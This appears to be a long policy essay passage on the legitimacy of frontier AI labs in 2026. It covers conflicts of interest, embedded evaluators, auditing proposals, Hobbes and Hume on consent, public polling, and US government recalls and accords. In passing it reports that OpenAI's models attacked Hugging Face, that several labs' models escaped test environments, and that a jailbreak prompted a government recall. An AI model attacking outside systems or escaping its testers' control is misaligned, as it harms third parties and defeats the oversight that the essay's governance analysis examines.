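Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The New York Times saw the emails and reported on them on September 29, 2026. According to its article, which Business Standard carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Outside researchers also told the Times that they had found flaws exposing staff messages and customers' chat logs, and that OpenAI at first disregarded them.

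OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company was committed to safety, took every report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns and acted at once when researchers reported flaws. He also conceded that it needed to improve its safety work faster and said that it had slowed some of its AI development, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article.

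Hindsight makes ignored warnings look decisive, but people at every large company warn their managers about disasters, and most of those disasters never happen. Nobody has shown that better monitoring would have stopped this attack. Even if the employees' warning was wrong, the executives' answer suggests a conflict of interest. The employees had asked about the primary interest, whether the tests were safe, and the executives answered with a secondary one, the release date. The executives may have had other reasons to think the monitoring was adequate, but none appear in the published account.

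A few days later, David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, described the same pressure. In more than three years at the company, he had helped to draft its risk framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases. In an article for The Atlantic, which 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026) summarises in Chinese, he wrote that OpenAI hurried from one launch to the next without becoming as careful as he thought necessary. He wanted labs to copy the aviation and nuclear industries, which use several layers of protection so that one human mistake does not cause a disaster. People who resign in protest tend to judge their old employers harshly, but Robinson was also criticising a system he had helped to build.

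### When labs acted against their interest

Labs have also made choices that cost them money or embarrassed them. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI paused training its most advanced models and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). In September OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models and disclosed six new incidents. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reported this under a headline about hidden errors. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed escapes from test environments. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission.

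The safety problems that labs have reported are good evidence that commercial interests do not always win. They are weaker evidence that the labs judge themselves well, because outsiders cannot count the problems that the labs missed or kept quiet. The most serious known case was the attack on Hugging Face, which the victim disclosed first.

If a conflict of interest biases a lab, more of its close calls will go its way than should, even if some go against it. Two of Anthropic's close calls fit that pattern. METR thought that the company's models might already have crossed a warning threshold, and the maintainers of open-source software rated far fewer flaws as serious than Anthropic's model did. A lab that sells both AI models and security scans benefits if its own models seem a little safer than they are and other people's software seems a little more dangerous. Two cases are too few to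 establish a bias, and the flaw ratings came from a model rather than a person, but outsiders could look for the same pattern in a longer record.

### What waiting costs, and who could order it

Anthropic's prospectus shows how strong its secondary interests are. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and still made an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is more than 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Anthropic is growing so quickly that it may well be able to pay, but only if customers keep buying its models, which they do partly because the models are among the best available.

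Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power make it financially riskier for the company to delay a model over safety concerns. A long delay could now leave it unable to pay for computers it has already promised to use, whereas a delay in 2021 would have disappointed a few investors. Executives signed those contracts before anyone knew how dangerous the next models would be.

Anthropic has tried to keep ordinary investors from controlling such decisions. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) describes how the company divides power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost every other matter, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through their own company. Public investors can share in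 the profits but have almost no control.

This arrangement reduces one conflict of interest, because shareholders cannot outvote the founders if they decide to delay a model. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would weaken their financial motive without reducing their voting power. But they would still have a great deal of money at stake, and their reputations also depend on the idea that Anthropic makes the world safer. Frederic Lane expected managers who own an organization that provides protection to keep the price of protection high, and the founders are closer to that position than the managers of most public companies. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

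The trustees are the closest thing Anthropic has to an impartial judge. A board with a majority chosen by the trustees could, in principle, stop a release that the founders wanted. Anthropic strengthened the trustees' position in April 2026, when it let the trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers, and required itself to brief the trustees regularly. But the company gives those briefings, so much of what the trustees know still comes from the people they are supposed to check. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. The trustees may be wise and independent, but the people whom Anthropic's models might harm did not choose them and cannot remove them.

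### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

The obvious way to address a lab's conflict of interest is to have outsiders judge its safety. Amodei promised in September 2026 to put outside evaluators inside Anthropic with access like that of employees. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow decisions and talk to staff. Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no agreed standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how to fund them.

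In October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR employee-level access. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require cuts in narrow categories it defined beforehand, such as customer data and model design details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it for money or operations.

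Anthropic compared inviting evaluators into a lab with banking, where government examiners work inside the largest banks. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, rejected the comparison in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is sincere but thinks that a company's good intentions become distorted in predictable ways. The government requires banks to accept examiners and backs those examiners with large fines, while a lab that invites its own evaluators can stop inviting them.

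Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much, he argued, the money will come from Anthropic's investors. If they earn a fifth of that, they will sit beside better-paid colleagues with the same skills and eventually apply for their jobs. The prospect of being hired gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism of the company.

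Karpf sees a closer parallel in Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen could have lost both if it upset its client. METR fits this comparison poorly because it refuses cash from the labs. Accenture fits better because it makes money by helping businesses use AI and would lose work if its findings frightened them away. Accenture was Andersen's consulting arm until it broke away in 2000, before the scandal.

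Karpf is right that an evaluator needs legal powers, but it must also be willing to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 outstanding warnings from Federal Reserve examiners. The examiners had the right to inspect the bank and the power to punish it, but they did not force it to fix its problems in time.

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the harshest case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. METR also accepts free use of the labs' models for research, which would cost a paying customer millions of dollars. It told journalists that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

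SE Gyges also traced METR's funding. The charity formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, funded the organisation from which METR grew. METR later received $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND, which the same charity had funded. SE Gyges suspected that the donors had always meant the money for METR but admitted having no proof. These ties are a conflict of interest in Thompson's sense, though they do not show that METR has ever softened a finding. METR deserves some credit for disclosing its social ties, but disclosure does not remove them.

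METR once described its role more modestly than Amodei did. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it had not audited any model or claimed to provide meaningful oversight, and that its priority was to develop the science of testing.

METR's reports of November 5, 2026 are a better test of its independence than its connections are. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which an evaluator afraid of losing its access would be unlikely to do. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

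That explanation is believable, but the conflict of interest is hard to escape. Publishing a trade secret that could speed up rivals is dangerous if the race is dangerous, but the secret is also worth a great deal of money, so Anthropic would want to keep it either way. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, which is broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR may have agreed to the broader terms before the newer ones took effect. Readers can now trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they still cannot check that judgment.

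### What an auditor could settle

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a fuller system. Auditors would use private information to verify a lab's claims about safety and security, and would examine the whole company as well as its models. An audit would therefore cover a model that causes harm before release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Because AI systems change quickly, auditors would state the conditions under which each finding is valid, and the finding would lapse when those conditions were no longer met.

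The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommended that leading labs soon move to the next level, where auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the lab, but nobody yet knows how to do that. For now, auditors can catch a lab's honest mistakes much better than they can catch determined deception.

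Several of the proposed rules would directly address the concerns Karpf and SE Gyges raise. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and labs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The proposal also calls for paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. A body modelled on the one Congress created for accountants after Enron would audit the auditors and could strike off the bad ones. The government would have the final say on its standards.

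Some of the people behind the proposal work for METR and other organisations that would probably do the auditing, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. But the rules they suggest would bind their own organisations first. METR's arrangement at Anthropic already provides some disclosure and deep access, but independent accreditation and a guarantee that Anthropic cannot end the access would have to come from outside the company.

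Even a fully independent auditor needs standards to judge a lab against. Brundage and colleagues would use the company's own safety policies, applicable regulations, and the best practice in the industry. Where regulation is thin, that leaves mostly standards that the labs wrote. If those standards omit a safeguard, an auditor with nothing else to go by would have to pass a lab that lacks it.

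## What public authorization would have to do

An independent auditor can tell the public whether a lab has kept its own rules, but cannot give the lab a right to make rules about other people's safety. The obvious source of that right is the public. In public authorization, a public body, such as a legislature or a regulator, grants a lab the right to build, release or contain dangerous AI. Whether such a grant would make the lab's position rightful depends on how the lab obtained the grant.

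Suppose a man spends the winter breaking windows on a shopping street at night. The shopkeepers then vote, 14 to 6, to hire him as their night watchman for $400 a month, and the windows stop breaking. He has a contract, majority support and an excellent record as a watchman, yet most people would still call this a racket.

### Hobbes and promises made in fear

*Leviathan* (Hobbes, 1651) contains an argument that would favour the watchman. Chapter 16, "Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated", says that acting by authority means acting with a "license from him whose right it is". Hobbes calls the agent an actor and the person who gives permission the author, who owns whatever the actor does within that permission. If the shopkeepers tell their watchman to tackle intruders and he injures one, they share the blame. A public that licensed a lab to train a dangerous model would likewise share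 responsibility for the result. But someone who merely pretends to have a commission is solely responsible for what he does, and a lab that acted in humanity's name without asking would be too.

Hobbes thought that a promise made out of fear could still be binding. In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, he argued that a prisoner of war who promises a ransom must pay it, because he received his life in exchange. Even a promise to pay a thief is binding, he wrote, "till the Civill Law discharge me". Chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, applies the same reasoning to governments. People choose a ruler because they fear one another, and submit to a conqueror because they fear him. If fear cancelled the conqueror's right to rule, Hobbes thought, it would cancel every other ruler's too. The conqueror gains this right not by winning the war but when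 the defeated promise to obey in return for their lives and bodily freedom. A captive in chains has made no such promise and may kill his captor.

Taken together, these chapters imply that a racket could become a government. If a strongman frightens people into submitting, their submission gives him the right to rule them. It also gives him far more authority than a watchman gets from a contract, because Hobbes's sovereign cannot forfeit his power or wrong his subjects, and he alone judges what their safety requires.

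Hobbes thought that a state's law can cancel promises made out of fear, so an American lab could not become sovereign by frightening Americans. Between countries, he saw no higher power that could do this. He thought that a weak prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it, and by the same reasoning a small country that accepted a foreign lab's terms for fear of being defenceless would be bound by them. But he held that nobody can give up the right to defend his own life, since people give up rights in order to stay alive. Even a public that had authorized a lab could therefore resist if the lab were about to get it killed.

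### The passenger who woke up at sea

David Hume's *Of the Original Contract* (1748) argues against the idea that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages cannot simply leave, so his staying does not show that he consents. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and would drown if he left it. Staying aboard does not mean that the man freely accepts the captain's command.

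Most people exposed to frontier AI were not asked before its development began, and they cannot move anywhere that a runaway model or an engineered virus could not reach. They do not consent to these risks by using a chatbot, just as a passenger taken to sea without being asked does not consent to the voyage by eating the ship's food.

Hume thought people could consent silently only if they believed the matter depended on their choice. His best example was a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its ruler and laws. He also described how a usurper comes to seem rightful. People obey him at first out of fear, then out of habit, and eventually take the length of his rule as proof of his right to rule. If labs went on making decisions about catastrophic risk for another ten years, people could come to accept their authority in the same way, out of habit rather than consent.

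### Concessions that subjects won

Tilly thought the social contract poorly described how European states arose, but his history includes a way out of the protection racket. When ordinary people vigorously resisted war taxes and conscription, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which then limited how the rulers could make war and build up their power. Similarly, if the shopkeepers all refused to pay and persuaded the local police chief to support them, the man charging them for protection might accept a fixed price, a written contract and a committee that could dismiss him.

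Rulers made concessions because they needed their subjects' money and labour. Tilly added that popular resistance achieved much more when part of the ruling class joined it, as the English gentry did against Charles I. The AI company employees who petitioned the US government to help pace AI could play a similar role, because labs depend on their staff.

But Tilly also observed that in the twentieth century, states increasingly got their weapons from other states. A ruler with a foreign supplier has less need to bargain with the people he rules. Similarly, a lab funded by investors can ignore the public for longer than one that depends on its customers, and a lab whose AI does most of the research has less to fear from a staff walkout. Limits on the labs will probably be easier to win through resistance while the labs still need many people's cooperation.

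### Six conditions, tried on one street

Hume's settler knew what he was agreeing to before he came, and he could have stayed at home. Hobbes held that an agreement binds a person only if he authorized it, and only as far as he authorized it. Tilly's subjects won courts and assemblies that could hold their rulers to limits. From these cases one can derive six conditions for a valid grant of authority to a lab. People must give it beforehand, with information from independent sources, and they must be able to refuse. The grant must come from the people exposed to the danger, or from someone entitled to act for them. It must bind the lab, and the people must be able to revoke it.

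Labs would have to get public permission before training a model, because a lab that asks only when it wants to release one has already made something that thieves could steal or that could escape from a test. Similarly, if the watchman began patrolling and sending bills in January, a vote in March can only decide whether to stop him, and by then the shopkeepers may have dismissed their old watchman. Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulators could eventually approve the largest training runs in advance, as they already do with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

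Suppose the watchman blames a gang from another street for the windows he broke. If the shopkeepers believe him and vote to hire him, they have agreed to pay for protection from the gang, not to pay the man who broke their windows. They need independent evidence, such as a camera recording or a police report, because he will not volunteer the truth. With AI, such evidence is hard to get before permission is given. Belfield notes that people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it, so nobody can give fully informed permission for a training run. A public body could therefore give permission in stages. It would approve training up to some limit, have outsiders test the result, and only then decide about the next stage.

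The street's vote most obviously fails the condition that people must be able to refuse. Fourteen shopkeepers voted yes because they knew their windows would be broken if they voted no. Their votes would mean more if the ballot were secret and the police had promised to guard the street whatever the result. But consent can be valid even when the alternative is bad. A patient who agrees to an operation to avoid dying has still consented, because the surgeon did not make him ill. A lab that tells legislators a foreign rival will build the same system if they refuse resembles the surgeon, provided that the warning is true and the lab did not help the rival catch up. The lab is closer to the watchman when legislators say yes because they need protection from its own models.

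A majority vote alone cannot accept a risk on behalf of people who had no part in it. Hobbes allowed an assembly to decide by majority, but only if every person it represented had agreed to be represented. Children cannot give that agreement. Hobbes let guardians act for them, but held that children become authors of what a guardian did only if they judge it reasonable once they are old enough. A legislature deciding about superintelligence would be a guardian in this sense for today's children and for people not yet born, so it would have to ask what they could reasonably accept later.

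Suppose the contract is for patrols from ten at night until six in the morning, and by June the man is searching customers' bags and demanding $700. Hobbes would agree that the shopkeepers never authorized this. He also argued that they need more than a written contract, because words are "too weak to bridle mens ambition, avarice, anger" unless people fear some power that can enforce them. A lab's safety framework lacks that enforcement if the lab can rewrite it, even when every rule in it is sensible.

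Finally, the public must be able to revoke a lab's authority without suffering harm as a result. Hobbes's sovereign fails this requirement because he cannot forfeit his power. With AI, the power to revoke permission depends on engineering as well as law. A government can order a company to stop selling a model, but it cannot recall a model that people have copied all over the world or one that nobody can shut down. Permission for such a system is permanent even if its terms require renewal, so the public would have to keep the power to stop the work before it reached that point.

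### Running the street and breaking the windows

Suppose the shopkeepers do everything properly. The police install a camera and publish what it shows. Three firms bid for the job, the families upstairs get a vote, and the street still chooses the man, because nobody knows more about breaking windows. He gets a one-year contract, which the street can end with a week's notice. The contract gives him a right to patrol, but he still has to pay for the windows broken last winter.

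The man made the danger, and he made himself the street's protector without asking. A fair vote fixes only the second wrong, because the people he protects have now given him the job. Forgiving the debt he owes for the first would be a separate decision, and only the shopkeepers whose windows he broke could make it.

A public that freely authorized a lab beforehand to build a dangerous model would have accepted both the danger and the lab's control over it. Similarly, if a town knowingly lets a quarry use explosives nearby, the residents who agreed cannot later complain merely that they live near explosives. The public's permission would not cover dangers the lab had already created, and it would not excuse carelessness.

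The hardest case is when people agree to the new arrangement because of the old danger. Suppose the man taught a dozen teenagers to break windows and can no longer stop them. He is sorry, threatens nobody, and is still the best watchman available. The street would be foolish to turn him away, but it needs him because of what he did. A lab would be in much the same position if it asked permission to build a stronger model to defend people against existing ones.

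Hobbes would accept the street's agreement without hesitation. It seems better to judge the man's two acts separately, as Robinson did with the forest fire and the firebreak. The shopkeepers have validly chosen tonight's guard, but he should not profit from a need he created. In a somewhat similar way, someone who saves a ship in danger normally earns a reward, but under the Salvage Convention of 1989 he can lose some or all of it if his own fault made the rescue necessary. A public could likewise accept a lab's protection at cost and make the lab pay for any damage, without endorsing the race that made the protection necessary. If the lab could still remove the danger itself and chose not to, it would be in the same position as the watchman at the start, and the public's agreement should not count at all.

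### One country's permission and everyone's risk

Even if the United States met all six conditions at home, an escaped model would also endanger people abroad. The all-affected principle in democratic theory holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Hume observed that even in democratic Athens, no law ever had the votes of a tenth of the people who had to obey it, counting women, slaves and foreigners. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote for superintelligence would represent only a small fraction of the people it might kill. A US licence could give a lab rights against Americans, but on Hobbes's account it would create no obligation for a farmer in Kenya, who did not authorize it.

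Taken literally, the principle is unworkable. American interest rates affect Brazilian households, but hardly anyone thinks Brazilians should therefore help choose the chairman of the Federal Reserve. A more modest version would apply only to grave dangers that people cannot avoid. It would leave most AI products to national law, but it would certainly cover a serious risk of human extinction.

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, in partnership with companies, at facilities with extensive security. Belfield argues that this could be safer, more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than a project led by large technology companies or by one state. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would check each country's regulation, and only countries that passed could import the most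 advanced AI chips. The plan relies on these chips having few suppliers. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods that governments control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, and says the case for them would weaken if developers no longer needed enormous amounts of computing power.

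A joint project would give more of the people at risk a government that could object on their behalf. But it would include only allies, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase. Under the chip rule, poorer countries that stayed out would lose the chips but still face the risk, so joining would not show that they approved of the project. The governments that jointly owned it would also want it to succeed, which would give them a conflict of interest like the labs'. Even so, the arrangement would come closer to meeting the six conditions than permission from a single country, as long as somebody outside the project judged its safety.

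### What people say when asked

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates and well-known figures from both left and right. Requiring public buy-in is a way of requiring public authorization, but the statement does not specify who would measure buy-in or how.

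The institute published a poll at the same time. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5 (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). It told them that superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks, that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. Transformer, which discloses that the institute gives money to its publisher, reports in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* that 30% then said nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

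The wording may have influenced these answers. Just before asking for their opinion, Bryson Gillette also told people something alarming, that many researchers think AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks. The question in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) was more one-sided. Between July 30 and August 4, 2025, Verasight told 1,509 adults that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place, but didn't mention any experts who disagreed. Of those adults, 67% were in favour, 16% opposed and 17% unsure.

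The autumn 2026 polls came after the summer's escapes. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, offered people four views of what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it. Superintelligence is less popular than AI in general. Shortly before the November elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of US voters opposed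 companies building it.

Few people want the labs to decide. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% would make the companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, companies came fourth, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations.

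But the politicians who would have to grant permission are not popular either. In the AP-NORC survey, 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, and that people most trusted experts outside government and the industry to provide it. These experts could supply the independent information that authorization needs, but an elected body would still have to decide.

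Answering a poll takes little effort and commits nobody to anything, so it is a weak substitute for voting. People can also support incompatible policies. Among Bryson Gillette's respondents, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, while regulating AI like ordinary software was more popular than the pause. Better information might not win the labs more support. Of the people who knew most about what AI can already do, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. But 52% of the respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development.

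The polls have faults, but they make it hard for a lab to claim that the public has silently agreed. The pollsters asked only Americans, so the results cannot show what people in other countries would accept.

### If no government meets the conditions

The labs could reply with Simmons's point that most people never chose their state, which Hume made more strongly. He thought almost every government had begun in conquest or usurpation. Even in England's Revolution of 1688, which his contemporaries considered a model of consent, a majority of about seven hundred men settled the succession for nearly ten million people. Hume called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation for a government, but so rare that governments must have some other foundation as well. A lab could object to being held to any standard that its own regulator fails, and add that a few governments have exposed the whole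 world to nuclear war for decades without asking people in other countries.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect consent, because no government could license an airline by that standard. But the conditions can be met to different degrees. A government that can lose an election or a court case meets several of them in part, while a lab restrained only by its own rules meets hardly any. Nuclear weapons are also a poor precedent, because many people think the governments that built them were wrong to impose that risk, and even people who disagree rarely conclude that private companies may do the same.

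Hume's own reason for tolerating imperfect governments does not help the labs either. He feared the collapse of government, and thought that when it happened, people were better off if a general with an obedient army took over than if they tried to choose a new ruler themselves. If a legislature refused to license superintelligence, people might wait longer for new medicines, and their country might lose its lead over a rival. Those are serious losses, but courts, police and elections would carry on as before.

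Hume also distinguished gradual improvements from sudden upheavals. He wrote that no individual is entitled to make "violent innovations", and thought them dangerous even for a legislature to attempt. He had political revolutions in mind, but the labs themselves say superintelligence would change the world at least as much.

How strictly the conditions apply should depend on what could go wrong. If people could repair a model's worst likely failure, approval from a competent national regulator may be enough, even though nobody abroad has voted on it. If a system might permanently escape human control, the public could not withdraw its permission after that happened. The public would therefore need much better independent evidence before agreeing and a real chance to refuse, and people in other countries would need some way to refuse too.

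## What governments have authorized so far

Governments have dealt with frontier AI mainly at release, after the model has been built. No American or European law requires a lab to get permission before training a model, so no government action so far meets the condition that permission come beforehand. The actions differ mostly in how well they meet the other five conditions, which range from independent information to the power to revoke permission.

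### A promise at the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, partly to keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

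The accord covers training, which most AI laws don't, but its controls are only promises by the labs. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, Basu reports, compared it to a constitution. Constitutions normally set out how to remove the people in charge, but under the accord the companies hire their own auditors, who report to the companies' boards. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set the safety standards.

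Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Congress has passed no law that would punish a lab for missing the deadline.

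### Voluntary testing and a compulsory recall

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that invites labs to show the government their most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A lab may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. The order states that it authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

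The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps in this scheme. Major labs might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The tests also cover only cyberattacks, so a model could pass them and still escape its makers' control, which is the danger Amodei now fears most.

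On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power. It issued a directive barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued against recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds, because the same standard applied to every lab would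 halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish the evidence needed to check the company's claims.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters about selling chips to China, but never one this broad. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The department was therefore able to make a popular product unavailable worldwide without anyone else's approval.

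The government lifted its restrictions in stages. It first allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 was back worldwide by July 1 (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). He reserved the right to demand a licence again if Anthropic broke its commitments. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers at first, then launched it widely after the administration agreed in July.

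Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). He makes the full argument in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a licence, but a lab that has watched the government withdraw a competitor's models will treat the next request as an order. Conner opposes the administration politically but concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, likewise describes the supposedly voluntary programme as "de facto involuntary" in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The description is probably right, since both a critic of the administration and someone who worked in it reached the same conclusion.

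The recall showed that a government can refuse a lab permission and can withdraw permission it has given. The recall worked only because Anthropic keeps its models on computers it controls. An elected government made the decision, but Congress had no part in it. Four days before the recall, Heath (2026) argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that mandatory licensing would need authority from a statute, which Trump's order did not invoke.

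Secrecy is the greatest weakness of this arrangement. In early August, the administration finished its framework for reviewing models but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced that the advocacy group Protect Democracy was suing for information about the framework, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release any. Outsiders therefore do not know which models the framework covers, or whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments that want to test them. Conner imagines a president giving one party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. Nothing suggests this has happened, but the public would have no way to find out while the rules are secret.

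### A lab that refused a government

Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's claim to decide how the military could use its models. The company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

Two courts have disagreed about the government's response. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the government made two parallel designations under different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, but the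 ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government has a serious argument that elected leaders, not an unelected company like Anthropic, should decide which lawful operations the army may carry out. A supplier that can alter a model could also do so during a war. But companies are normally free to turn down a contract. Amodei also argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could piece together the most private details of every citizen's life from public information, which existing civil liberties law was not designed for. If he is right, a promise to use AI only for lawful purposes protects citizens less than it seems to.

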